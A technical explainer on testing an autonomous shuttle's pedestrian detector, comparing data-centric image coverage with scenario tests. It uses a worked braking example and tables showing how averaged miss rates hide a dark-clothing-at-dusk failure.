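In one scenario drawn from these conditions, a person steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, and the shuttle must stop at least 1 m short. Braking at 2.5 m/s², it needs 5 m to stop. This leaves 4 m, or 0.8 seconds, before the brakes must take effect. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the detector has 0.6 seconds, enough for six images. The shuttle fails if the detector misses the person in four or more of the six.

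The data-centric version requires the engineer to express the same domain as properties of images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person of height h at distance d appears 1,000 × h/d pixels tall, so people 1.0 to 1.9 m tall at distances of 2 to 25 m appear 40 to 950 pixels tall. The ODD also needs ranges for light, rain, and contrast between clothing and background, with a distribution for each.

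The engineer can then sort the images, here without counting dry weather as an extreme:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Nominal | An adult 10 m away at noon, about 170 pixels tall |
| Edge case | A child 1 m tall, 25 m away at noon, 40 pixels tall |
| Corner case | The same child at 50 lux |
| Outlier | A person in falling snow |
| Inlier | A night image taken at 5 lux but recorded as 500 lux |
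| Novelty | A person in front of a low sun, if the engineer would have excluded low sun but did not list the sun's angle |

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends stating a performance requirement with the conditions in which it applies. For example, a detector might have to find people in at least 95% of images taken at 50 lux or more and in rain of up to 7.6 mm/h.

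Now suppose the detector has trouble with dark clothing at dusk. Pai's formula, with six images and four misses, gives the probability that the shuttle fails to stop in time:

| Encounters | Share | Miss rate per image | Failures to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing at dusk | 4% | 40% | 18% |
| All others | 96% | 3% | 0.001% |
| All, using the average miss rate | 100% | 4.5% | 0.006% |
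| All, calculated separately and then combined | 100% | 4.5% | 0.7% |

The detector meets its 95% requirement. Using the average miss rate, an engineer would expect one failure in about 18,000 encounters, but the true figure is one in 140. Even the second figure assumes that errors are independent within each group.

Breaking down the results by light and contrast would reveal the problem, as long as the data set contained enough people in dark clothing at dusk. A scenario test would reveal it only if the person stepping out wore dark clothes at dusk, and even then the shuttle would pass a single run 82% of the time. Twenty runs would have a 98% chance of producing at least one failure, but the testers would then have to find out whether the detector, the software or the brakes had caused it.

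Other faults would be easier to find in one version than in the other:

| Fault | Data tests of the detector | Scenario tests of the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Night images have the wrong light level | Found by checking the labels | Not found directly |
| The software forgets a person who passes behind a lamp post | Not found | Found if a test includes a lamp post |
| The shuttle and a pedestrian keep stopping for each other | Not found | Found if the pedestrian can react |
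| The brakes take 0.5 s to respond | Not found | Found if the detector needs more than three images |
| Low sun hides a person | Found if the data include it | Found if a test includes it |

A scenario test can miss the brake fault because a good detector can compensate for it. If the detector finds the person in the first three images, the software applies the brakes 0.3 seconds earlier than necessary. This offsets the extra 0.3 seconds the brakes take, and the shuttle still stops 1 m short.

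Translating the scenario into data preserves the distance, light and rain but loses the order of events, the 0.6-second deadline and the effect of braking on the next image. Shuffling the six images would not change the coverage or the recall. The engineer can recover some of the lost information by keeping the images in sequence and setting a requirement for each group of six.

Translating the data into scenarios loses information about how often conditions occur. A scenario specifies one light level and one set of clothes, so it does not show that dark clothing at dusk accounts for 4% of encounters. Testers have to record this share separately and use it to weight their results.

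The engineer can connect the two versions by saving the camera images from every scenario run and checking the detector's output on each image. The engineer could then count how many times the detector missed the person, even in a successful run, and see after a failed run whether it had found the person in time. Even in a run the shuttle passed, the engineer could notice the slow brakes by using the recording to measure the delay between the third detection and the moment the shuttle began to slow down.
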